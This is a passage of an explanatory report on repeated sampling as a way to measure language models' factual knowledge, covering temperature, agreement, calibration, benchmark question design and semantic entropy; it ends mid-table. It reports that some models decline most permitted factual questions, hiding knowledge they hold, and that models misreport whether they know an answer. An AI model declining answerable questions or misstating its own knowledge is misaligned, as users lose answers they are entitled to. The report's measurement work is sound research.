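# Whether Repeated Sampling Reveals What a Language Model Knows

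## Sampled answers, knowledge and self-knowledge: the basic ideas

Repeated sampling is a way of studying what a large language model knows. A researcher asks the model the same question many times and looks at how far the answers agree. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions by generating continuations. This report is about factual questions that the model answers from its parameters (the numbers it acquired in training), without web search or other tools.

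In an invented example, someone asks a model "In what year did the last keeper leave the Carrow Point lighthouse?" 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model answers 1987 eleven times, 1989 four times and 1985 three times, and declines to answer twice. Each of the 20 responses is a *sample*. Whether the model knew the year depends on what the right year is and on what "know" means. Part of the pattern in the responses also comes from a setting unrelated to the question.

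Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for this work. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on a problem 40 times and took the most common final answer, a procedure now known as majority voting. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the 40 answers agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model can predict which questions it will get right. Sampling has since become a standard tool for detecting false answers. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) list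 consistency across samples as one of five families of detection methods, but warn that such methods struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on the prompts and the sampling method.

### Why the same question draws different answers

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token $v$ with score $z_v$ gets probability $e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Two runs on the lighthouse question can therefore produce different digits, even though the model is the same in both.

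*Temperature*, written $T$, controls how far the draw departs from the likeliest tokens. The software divides every score by $T$ before applying softmax, a device that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traces to work on neural networks from 1985. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate with. Raise each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

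$$P_T(x)=\frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Temperatures above one make the probabilities more even.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model produces the lighthouse answer in a single step and that its probabilities at $T=1$ match the 20 samples exactly. At $T=0.5$, each probability is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares. For 1987, the square is 0.55² = 0.3025 and the four squares add up to 0.375, so the new probability is 0.3025 / 0.375, or about 0.81. The other columns are calculated the same way, with rounding.

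| Answer | $T=0$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 100% | 81% | 55% | 39% |
| 1989 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 24% |
| 1985 | 0% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Declines | 0% | 3% | 10% | 17% |

One set of parameters yields a bare majority, a large majority or unanimity, depending on a number the experimenter picked. So a report that a model's answers agree 81% of the time means little without the temperature. (Real answers are messier than the table. "1987" may take several tokens, temperature acts on each of them separately, and "It was 1987" reaches the same answer by another route. The formula is exact for tokens and only a rough guide for whole answers.)

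The sampling temperature should be high enough for the model's alternative answers to appear, but not so high that the sampling itself adds errors. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at $T=1$, which is the model's own distribution. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and for most models also discarded all but the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. Discarding unlikely tokens can help because, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, even at $T=1$ the draw occasionally lands on a token of very low probability, and the text can degenerate from there. On factual questions from TriviaQA, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) found that higher temperatures made the answers more varied and less accurate. The paper's uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy (a measure of how widely samples spread over different meanings), worked best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

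Several commercial models no longer let the experimenter choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and Anthropic says that any non-default value produced an error on its earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. An error message that a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows a GPT-5 model accepting only the default value of 1. Claude Fable 5.2 also has "thinking" permanently enabled, so it can generate intermediate reasoning before it answers. An experimenter can still ask such a model about the lighthouse 20 times, but cannot check how the count changes with temperature. Some of the variation in the answers may also come from differences in the reasoning.

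Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee 20 identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the answers from commercial services still vary at that setting. It says the main cause is that servers handle requests in batches whose size changes with the load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The lab wrote numerical routines whose results don't depend on batch size and got Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to run deterministically. A little variation at $T=0$ may therefore reflect how busy the server was.

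### Agreement and the correct share

*Agreement* is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 11 out of 20, or 55%, in the lighthouse example. Anyone can compute it without knowing when the keeper left. The *correct share* is the share of samples that match a trusted answer, so computing it requires an answer key. The *error rate* is the share of wrong answers among the samples in which the model answered, here 18.

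| If the true year is | Agreement | Correct share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 55% | 55% | 39% |
| 1989 | 55% | 20% | 78% |
| 1985 | 55% | 15% | 83% |
| Some other year | 55% | 0% | 100% |

We can measure agreement among a model's sampled answers without knowing the correct answer. This makes agreement useful for questions that nobody has checked, but it also means that agreement alone cannot establish that an answer is true. The claim that a model's usual answer is probably right is an empirical one about models and questions, and it needs evidence from questions with known answers.

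A model can also have a high correct share and low agreement. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would have a correct share of about 75%, because most integers in that range are composite. Its agreement would be close to zero, and it would have shown no knowledge of which numbers are composite.

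Even calculating the share of correct answers requires a rule for declined answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw eight samples per question at $T=1$ and divide the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out any response that their grading model could not mark as either. If 1987 is right, the lighthouse question scores 11/18, or 61%, by that rule. Dividing by all 20 samples gives 55%. The choice made little difference in their data because the excluded responses were rare (under 5%), but it could matter a great deal with a model that often declines.

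Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate. If each sample is assumed to have the same probability of answering 1987, that probability could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

Majority voting also helps less with a question like this, which asks only for a date, than with a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues argued that many lines of reasoning lead to a hard problem's one right answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers, so the vote filters out mistakes. A model that gives only a date writes out no reasoning, so as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the year to which the model assigns the highest probability. That is roughly the answer a single sample at $T=0$ would give. The other samples add only the size of the majority.

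### Encoding, recall and self-knowledge

People who sample a model's answers usually want to answer one of three questions, which are easy to confuse. Is the fact encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model's parameters? Can the model produce it when asked? And can the model assess, even roughly, whether either is true?

The samples most directly measure production, or *recall*. If the right year is 1987, the model recalls it a little more than half the time, for this wording and at this temperature. Whether that counts as being able to produce the answer depends on the threshold. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the graded answers to be correct, which the model would achieve on the lighthouse question. A hospital might reasonably want a higher threshold for drug doses.

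Correct answers are much stronger evidence about encoding than wrong ones. Eleven correct answers make it likely that the parameters contain the date, although a model that had only learned that lighthouses on that coast lost their keepers in the late 1980s might guess 1987 fairly often. If all twenty answers were wrong, the fact might be missing, or the parameters might contain it but the model might fail to recall it in response to this question. Calderon and colleagues found many facts of the second kind in current models.

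*Self-knowledge* is the model's ability to represent or report what it does and does not know. The spread of answers across three different years doesn't by itself show that the model knew it was unsure, because it produced each of the 20 answers without access to the other 19. The two declined answers are better evidence, but their interpretation depends on the correct year. If it is 1987, the model twice disclaimed a fact that it could usually produce. If it is 1985, the model should have declined far more often than it did.

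Asking a model whether it knows the answer does not solve the problem. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question was preceded by "Do you know the answer?" In another, the model replied that it did not know when given the question alone, and invented a detailed answer to the "do you know" version. These two examples do not show how common the mismatch is, but they do establish that producing an answer and reporting that one has it are separate behaviours, which researchers have to test separately. Kadavath and colleagues similarly distinguish asking a model whether a given answer is correct, which is a question about the world, from asking whether it can answer correctly, which is a question about the model.

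### What a knowledge boundary is

Researchers often speak of a model's *knowledge boundary*, the division between the facts it can supply and the facts it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), distinguishes several such boundaries.

Li and colleagues base their definitions on the many ways of asking about a fact. Let $Q$ be the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express the fact, and let $\hat{Q}$ be the few that a tester tries. A pair succeeds if the model's probability of giving the correct answer exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$. A fact lies inside the *parametric* boundary if at least one pair in $Q$ succeeds, which they take to mean that the model's parameters contain the fact. It lies inside the *outward* boundary, the one that a test confirms, if every pair in $\hat{Q}$ succeeds. A third, *universal*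 boundary encloses everything that humans know. These boundaries divide knowledge into four types.

| Type | Condition | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Every pair in $\hat{Q}$ succeeds | The model denies that the earth is flat, even after a passage of misinformation |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Some pair in $Q$ succeeds, some pair in $\hat{Q}$ fails | The misinformation leads the model to agree that the earth is flat, but it recovers if the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking |
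| Model-specific unknown | Every pair in $Q$ fails | The model names Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 US election |
| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q$ is empty | The date on which Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars |

(The formula for the last type has a slip in it. It picks these items out of a set that the survey has defined as knowledge humans possess, and then describes them as unknown to humans. The intention is clear enough.)

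In the lighthouse example, suppose that 1987 is correct and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The fact qualifies as prompt-agnostic, but only because the tester has tried a single wording, which produced 11 correct answers out of 20. If the tester then tries "When did Carrow Point lighthouse lose its last keeper?" and the probability of a correct answer is only 0.4, the fact becomes prompt-sensitive. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.6 would have put the fact outside the outward boundary even without a second wording. The model hasn't changed in either case, so a claim about a knowledge boundary is only as informative as its description of the test.

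The parametric boundary is hard to establish for a different reason. One success that isn't a guess is enough to show that a fact lies inside it, but showing that a fact lies outside would require trying every possible way of asking, which is impossible. Calderon and colleagues use the same contrast between one success and success in every case, but with a small set of tasks that can actually be run. They say a model encodes a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia context, and knows the fact if it succeeds on all four ordinary questions. They concede that a model may encode a fact and still fail both encoding tasks. According to the survey, most of the methods it covers locate only the outward boundary. The same is true of repeatedly sampling a single question.

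### Calibration

If agreement is to serve as a confidence figure, there has to be some way of checking it. *Calibration* is the match between a confidence figure and the rate at which answers with that figure are correct. In numbers:

- 100 answers with a confidence of 70% each, of which 70 are correct: calibrated.
- 100 answers with a confidence of 90% each, of which 60 are correct: overconfident by 30 points.

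Nobody can therefore say whether the lighthouse answer alone is calibrated, because the keeper either left in 1987 or did not. To test calibration, one would need a large batch of questions on which agreement was near 55%, and would then check whether the most common answer was right on about 55% of them.

Calibration also depends on temperature. In the simplified example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises agreement on the lighthouse question from 55% to 81%, but the most common answer is still 1987. If the same happens across the whole batch, confidence rises while the accuracy of the most common answers stays the same, so agreement cannot be calibrated at both temperatures. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. The probabilities these models gave to answer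 options looked badly miscalibrated, which the researchers attributed to the training concentrating probability on whatever earns the most reward. Recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The researchers cautioned that heavier training of this kind might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence figures help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 60 out of 100 trivia questions right and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help identify the 40 mistakes.

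## Which questions make suitable probes

A *probe question* is one that a researcher asks to test whether a model knows a fact. Checking calibration requires many such questions, and researchers can easily mistake defects in the questions for defects in the model. The lighthouse question would be a poor choice because it may have more than one defensible answer. Suppose the last resident keeper left Carrow Point in 1987 and a part-time keeper stayed on until 1989. A model that had learned both facts might split its samples between the two years, and anyone who saw only the split would conclude that the model was uncertain.

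### What a probe question needs

A probe therefore needs a single indisputable answer, which depends mostly on how the question is worded. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. The answer to where Barack and Michelle Obama met could be "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company".

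The answer also has to stay the same over time and be checkable. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with other websites. (This is Bojie Li, not the Li of the knowledge-boundary survey.) The entries for river mouths matched every time and those for founding years about 95% of the time, but only 25% of those for headquarters did. Wikidata still listed the electronics firm Roku in Los Gatos years after it moved to San Jose. These rates are rough because they come from only about 120 checks. Some entries had never been right. For example, Wikidata credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it. Scored against that entry, a model that answered "Giacometti" in all 20 samples would have had an agreement of 100% and a correct share of zero.

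Shared names cause a similar problem. "In what year was Putnam founded?" cannot be answered unless the question specifies which Putnam, and about 12% of Li's more obscure Wikidata questions initially had this flaw.

A question does not test whether a model remembers the answer if the model can work it out from a rule. For example, chemists name undiscovered elements by using a fixed syllable for each digit of the atomic number, so a model can produce "ununennium" for element 119 without having read the word.

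The questions should range from famous facts to very obscure ones. If the model gets them all right or all wrong, the researcher learns nothing about where its knowledge stops.

### How far guessing can go

The answer should also be hard to guess. If a model doesn't know the answer and picks at random from $m$ equally likely possibilities, one sample is right with probability $1/m$, and at least one of 20 is right with probability $1-(1-1/m)^{20}$. The last column below gives the average agreement, which is the share of the 20 samples that give the most common answer. Agreement is always at least 5% because the most common answer appears at least once.

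| Possible answers | One sample right | At least one of 20 right | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (2) | 50% | over 99.99% | 59% |
| A year within a known decade (10) | 10% | 88% | 22% |
| A year within five centuries (500) | 0.2% | 4% | 7% |
| A surname from a list of 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |

A model that knows nothing reaches a higher average agreement on the yes/no question than the 55% in the lighthouse example. Calderon and colleagues' threshold, more than half of eight answers correct, doesn't help much either, because a model that guesses at random passes it on 36% of yes/no questions. The same model would almost never pass if the answer could be any year in a span of five centuries.

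Real models don't guess evenly, and this usually makes matters worse. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the model guesses answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share of questions to which $a$ is the right answer, the expected share of lucky hits is

$$h=\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$$

Suppose the right answer is "yes" to 80% of the questions in a batch, and the model always answers "yes". Then $h = 1 \times 0.8 = 80\%$, and the samples agree perfectly, even though the model knows none of the facts. Similarly, if a model asked for a footballer's surname has worked out only that the player is Korean, it might answer "Kim" in a third of its samples, and it will sometimes be right.

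Li estimates that a founding year has about 500 plausible values, or 9 bits of information, but a model that can place an institution in the right decade is choosing among only ten years. Models also tend to guess at years. In Li's tests, they gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years and to under 1% of questions about capitals. Wrong guesses are tolerable in a probe because they are easy to score and cause less trouble than lucky ones.

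### SimpleQA and the price of choosing hard questions

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had human annotators write each question with an answer and a supporting web page. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions. After excluding mistakes by the grader and the annotator, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. For example, the question of when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce went on show at a Canadian exhibition had two correct answers, because the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

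A 3% fault rate hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which failed to answer 62% of SimpleQA correctly in 2024. For a model that missed only 20%, faulty questions could account for about one miss in seven. They would also tend to produce the most misleading pattern, in which a model repeatedly gives a correct answer that is marked wrong.

The writers also had to make the questions hard. For each question, the writer saw four responses from OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the four responses are independent, the question passes with probability $1-p^4$. This probability is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, 19% at $p=0.95$ and 4% at $p=0.99$. SimpleQA therefore consists of questions whose answers GPT-4 either didn't know or recalled unreliably,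 and a score on it is a poor measure of how much a model knows in general.

Filtering also causes a subtler problem for anyone studying agreement. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right in 95% of samples and always gives the same wrong answer to each of 10 others. Agreement is high on all 110, and the most common answer is right on 91% of them. The filter removes about 81 of the 100 questions the model usually gets right and none of the 10 it gets wrong, so the most common answer is right on only about two thirds of those that remain. The model is as reliable as before, but the selection makes its agreement look like a worse guide to the truth. These numbers are invented, but real ones would be biased in the same direction, at least for the models used in the filtering. This bias is relevant to the test in which Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times.

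Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models to check whether the filter had made the questions hard only for OpenAI's. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 29% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%, which complicates the comparison, but the questions were clearly hard for both.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrects many remaining problems in SimpleQA and reduces it to 1,000 questions. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because annotators had found an easy way to produce hard questions. The Google team kept at most one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, along with questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and answer types, and resolved or discarded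 cases in which sources conflicted. They gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct for the number of UN volunteers in 2019.

Some mistakes remained even after this. One of the paper's examples gives the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as 33.7738, which is actually its longitude. A model that always gave the correct latitude, about 14 degrees south, would score zero on the question.

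Cleaning made the test easier, as one would expect if some of the models' apparent errors were errors in the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score, which averages its accuracy over all questions with its accuracy over those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues reconciled sources and added ranges. They then removed 73 questions that a group of leading models had all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6%. SimpleQA Verified therefore has better answers than SimpleQA, but its questions have been selected for difficulty a second time. GPT-4o, one of the models used in that selection, scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old. The selection may well explain the drop, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor was also used, lost only 1.4 points.

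Questions chosen to be hard for the models of 2024 become easier for later models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. On a newer test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score, 79%, even though Artificial Analysis had already removed questions that had become too easy. Published questions can also leak into training data. Epoch AI, which runs a *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard, suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that leakage has had little effect on scores on that test.

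### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li defined difficulty differently, by which models can answer a question. The test is meant to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, on the theory that a bigger model can store more obscure facts. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers, and a question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly.

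| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers | Questions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 166 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 152 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 51 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 32 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 0 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 0 |
| 7 | None | 0 |

Li first had GPT-5 write the questions. About 82% of its candidates landed in the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty specified in the prompt. This is probably because a model can only write a question with a correct answer if it can produce that answer itself, and the facts it produces most readily are mostly ones that other models have learned too. A batch of probe questions generated by a language model will therefore be full of facts that models know, and the models tested on it will look well informed.

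The harder questions came from outside records. Wikidata supplied 557, many of them about when an institution was founded. Another 345 came from databases of computer-science publications and asked for a researcher's field, along with a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The extra detail was meant to catch models that merely guessed a plausible field. Li left out machine-learning researchers because their work is unusually common in training data.

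Obscure questions were much harder to write correctly than easy ones. When Li tried new kinds of Wikidata facts in the obscure tiers, between a third and almost half of the candidates failed a check against other websites. Li added a country, date or other detail to questions with ambiguous names. A later automatic search for namesakes and duplicate labels flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, which left 1,311 for the final analysis. Li also corrected five answers in the key, and those questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5. They had looked like facts that no model knew because correct answers had been marked wrong.

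Li dropped any question that a larger landmark model missed but a smaller one answered, treating it as ambiguous. This filter removed about 15% of the questions. Many of them probably were ambiguous, but a smaller model can also be right by luck, and a larger one can fail to recall a fact that its parameters contain. A researcher studying such recall failures would want to keep these questions. The landmark method also inflates the landmark models' own scores, so Li discounts Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of about 90% on tier 6.

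A subject's fame is a poor substitute for tiers like these. In Li's data, models got 30% of names and 26% of years right for the least prominent entities, compared with 73% of names and 47% of years for the most prominent. A famous bridge may appear on thousands of pages, very few of which give the year it opened.

### Why mathematics problems are different

Li excluded answers that a model could work out. If a model gets 17 × 24 wrong in 19 of 20 samples, it probably still has everything it needs to reach 408, and writing out the steps may fix the slip. If it gets the founding year of a provincial museum wrong, reasoning cannot supply the year unless the parameters contain it or something that implies it. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is therefore evidence about skill, whereas a wrong date is evidence about storage or recall. A reader can also recognise a valid proof when only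 one sample in 20 contains one, but a single correct year among 19 wrong ones looks just like the others.

Li's measurements fit this distinction. Across 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the middle tiers and there was none in tier 7, as would be expected if reasoning helps a model recall a fact but cannot create one. Models of a given size have improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that depends heavily on reasoning. On SimpleQA they have improved by 0.03 points a month, though this figure is based on only ten models.

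Some questions test both knowledge and reasoning. One question in SimpleQA Verified is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model could get this wrong because it lacks a birth date or because it subtracts badly, and a researcher can't tell which from the answer alone. Haas and colleagues labelled 3.7% of the benchmark's questions as requiring reasoning, so researchers can leave those out.

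### Models that decline to answer

Even a well-chosen question can't measure what a model knows if the model declines to answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Li concludes that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. This is plausible, because a model rarely knows much less than its predecessor, but the scores don't prove it. Nobody can tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer, and some of the older model's correct answers may have been good guesses.

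Epoch AI found equally large differences on SimpleQA Verified. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction is therefore part of the probe, and scores are comparable only if the models received the same instruction.

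According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Telling a model to guess will likewise elicit some facts it knew but would have withheld, along with answers based on no knowledge. To measure how much these uninformed answers agree across samples, a researcher needs questions whose answers the model cannot know.

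### Control questions

Such *control questions* take the same form as the real probes but have no true answer, because they ask about invented people, places or books. The lighthouse question is an example, since Carrow Point is made up. A model that answered 1987 in 11 of 20 samples would show 55% agreement about an event that never happened.

A model's answers can largely agree even when a question has no single right answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested this with number sequences that fit more than one rule. (In a simpler example than theirs, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one, then two, then three.) A model continued the sequence in one conversation and stated the rule in another. The two responses counted as consistent if the rule generated the whole sequence, including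 the model's continuation. Three OpenAI models of the time were consistent in 67% to 82% of cases, whereas random choices among the valid answers would have matched in only 8.5% to 15%. Telling the models to choose randomly made little difference.

The experiment establishes that a model can have a stable preference among answers when nothing in the question favours one of them. It doesn't show how much repeated samples would have agreed, because it compared two different tasks at temperature zero. The models are also long out of date, and they didn't lack knowledge, as several answers were correct.

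Li's data suggest that the same goes for invented facts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share most of their parameters, gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both answered incorrectly. For models from different companies the typical figure was zero. Wrong answers of this kind are evidently not fresh random draws from hundreds of options, and something in the parameters favours particular ones. (Li also sampled at temperature zero, where a slight preference is enough to decide the answer, so agreement at higher temperatures could be a good deal lower.)

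Questions about invented things can serve as controls, to estimate how often a model's answers agree when it is only guessing. Suppose a researcher asks when the last keeper left each of 200 invented lighthouses, and agreement reaches 70% on ten of them, or 5%. The researcher then asks the same question about 1,000 real lighthouses, and agreement reaches 70% on 150. If the model guesses about real lighthouses as it does about invented ones, guessing would account for at most about 50 of the 150. The other 100 or so would reflect something the model has learned about those lighthouses, whether or not it is true.

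The comparison depends on that condition, so the invented names have to sound like the real ones, and a search should confirm that nobody has built a lighthouse at Carrow Point. A model may also decline more often when it doesn't recognise a name, in which case the controls will understate how much it guesses about places it has only slight information on. The instruction to guess reduces this problem. However, controls cannot expose a falsehood that the model picked up in training. If a popular guidebook printed the wrong year for a real lighthouse, the model may repeat that year in every sample, and the controls won't reveal the error because no guidebook lists the invented lighthouses.

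## From a set of answers to a score

A researcher with good questions and a set of controls still has to turn each batch of answers into a number. For the lighthouse question, the researcher draws the 20 samples, removes differences in wording, groups the answers that mean the same thing, decides what to do with the two declined answers, and then calculates a score. Researchers make different choices at each step, so they can report different scores for the same model and question.

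### Drawing and grouping the answers

Each sample should come from a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat or avoid them. This precaution may matter less than expected. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared five answers requested in one call with five from separate calls, using a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, the consistency of the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well with both methods, but separate calls gave somewhat better calibration.

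The answers are rarely just a year. One sample might read "1987" and another "The last keeper left Carrow Point in 1987." A short program can extract the year from both. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, wrote similar parsers for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting tasks, so that 26 and 26.00 counted as one answer. They found that the spread of the parsed answers predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy did. The two measures were almost bound to perform similarly, since their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match. Still, grouping answers is clearly much easier when the question has a short, standard answer.

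Grouping free-form answers requires a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. The usual test is *bidirectional entailment*, which groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. It would group "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris", but not "1987" with "September 1987", because the year doesn't imply the month. If five of the eleven 1987 answers gave the month, the test would split the largest group into groups of six and five, and the model would look much less sure of the year than it is.

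Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that their method wrongly flagged an answer from Meta's Llama 2 as unreliable because the model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Telling the model to give only the year would probably have prevented the error.

### Agreement, entropy and correct share

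Without the two declined answers, the lighthouse question has 18 answers in groups of 11, 4 and 3. *Entropy* measures how widely they spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that fall in group $i$. The terms for 1987, 1989 and 1985 are 0.301, 0.334 and 0.299, which add up to about 0.93 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Entropy is zero if all 18 answers agree and 2.89 if they all differ. The last column of the table treats declining as a fourth answer.

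| Score | Declined answers left out | Declined answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 11/18 = 61% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Entropy | 0.93 nats | 1.17 nats |
| Correct share, if 1989 is right | 4/18 = 22% | 4/20 = 20% |

Entropy depends on the minority answers as well as the most common one. It would be 0.67 if the seven answers other than 1987 had all named the same year, and 1.42 if they had named seven different years. Agreement would be 61% in both cases.

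Some researchers compare answers in pairs instead. The 18 answers form 153 pairs, of which 64 match, giving a score of 42%. Hobelsberger and colleagues averaged the similarity of pairs, and on TriviaQA their consistency score averaged 38% for a model that was right 51% of the time. At least part of that gap comes from counting pairs, so the model may be less underconfident than it looks.

The rule for declined answers has a much larger effect if a model declines 11 times and gives the answer 1987 nine times. If the declined answers are left out, agreement is 100% and entropy is zero. For GPT-4, which often declined, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Under that rule, the same 20 responses would get the maximum uncertainty instead of zero. Reporting the share of declined answers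 separately avoids the problem.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* is this kind of entropy, calculated over groups of answers with the same meaning. The measure first appeared in the 2023 paper *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into its best-known form in the journal *Nature*. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw ten answers at temperature 1, excluding very unlikely tokens.
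2. Take the answers in turn and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If a language model judges that the two entail each other, add the answer to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and calculate the entropy.

For a question $x$, an answer $s$ and a group $c$, the calculation before rescaling is

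$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

In practice, they also adjusted each answer's probability for its length, because longer sentences are automatically less probable. The third step needs token probabilities, which commercial services don't always supply. The *discrete* version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so the lighthouse figure of 0.93 is a discrete semantic entropy.

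Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random draw could easily have produced a different one. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 test questions from each of five sets, which ranged from trivia to biomedicine and mathematics word problems. Each model also answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 graded that answer. If the method works, semantic entropy should be higher where the graded answer is wrong.

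They measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
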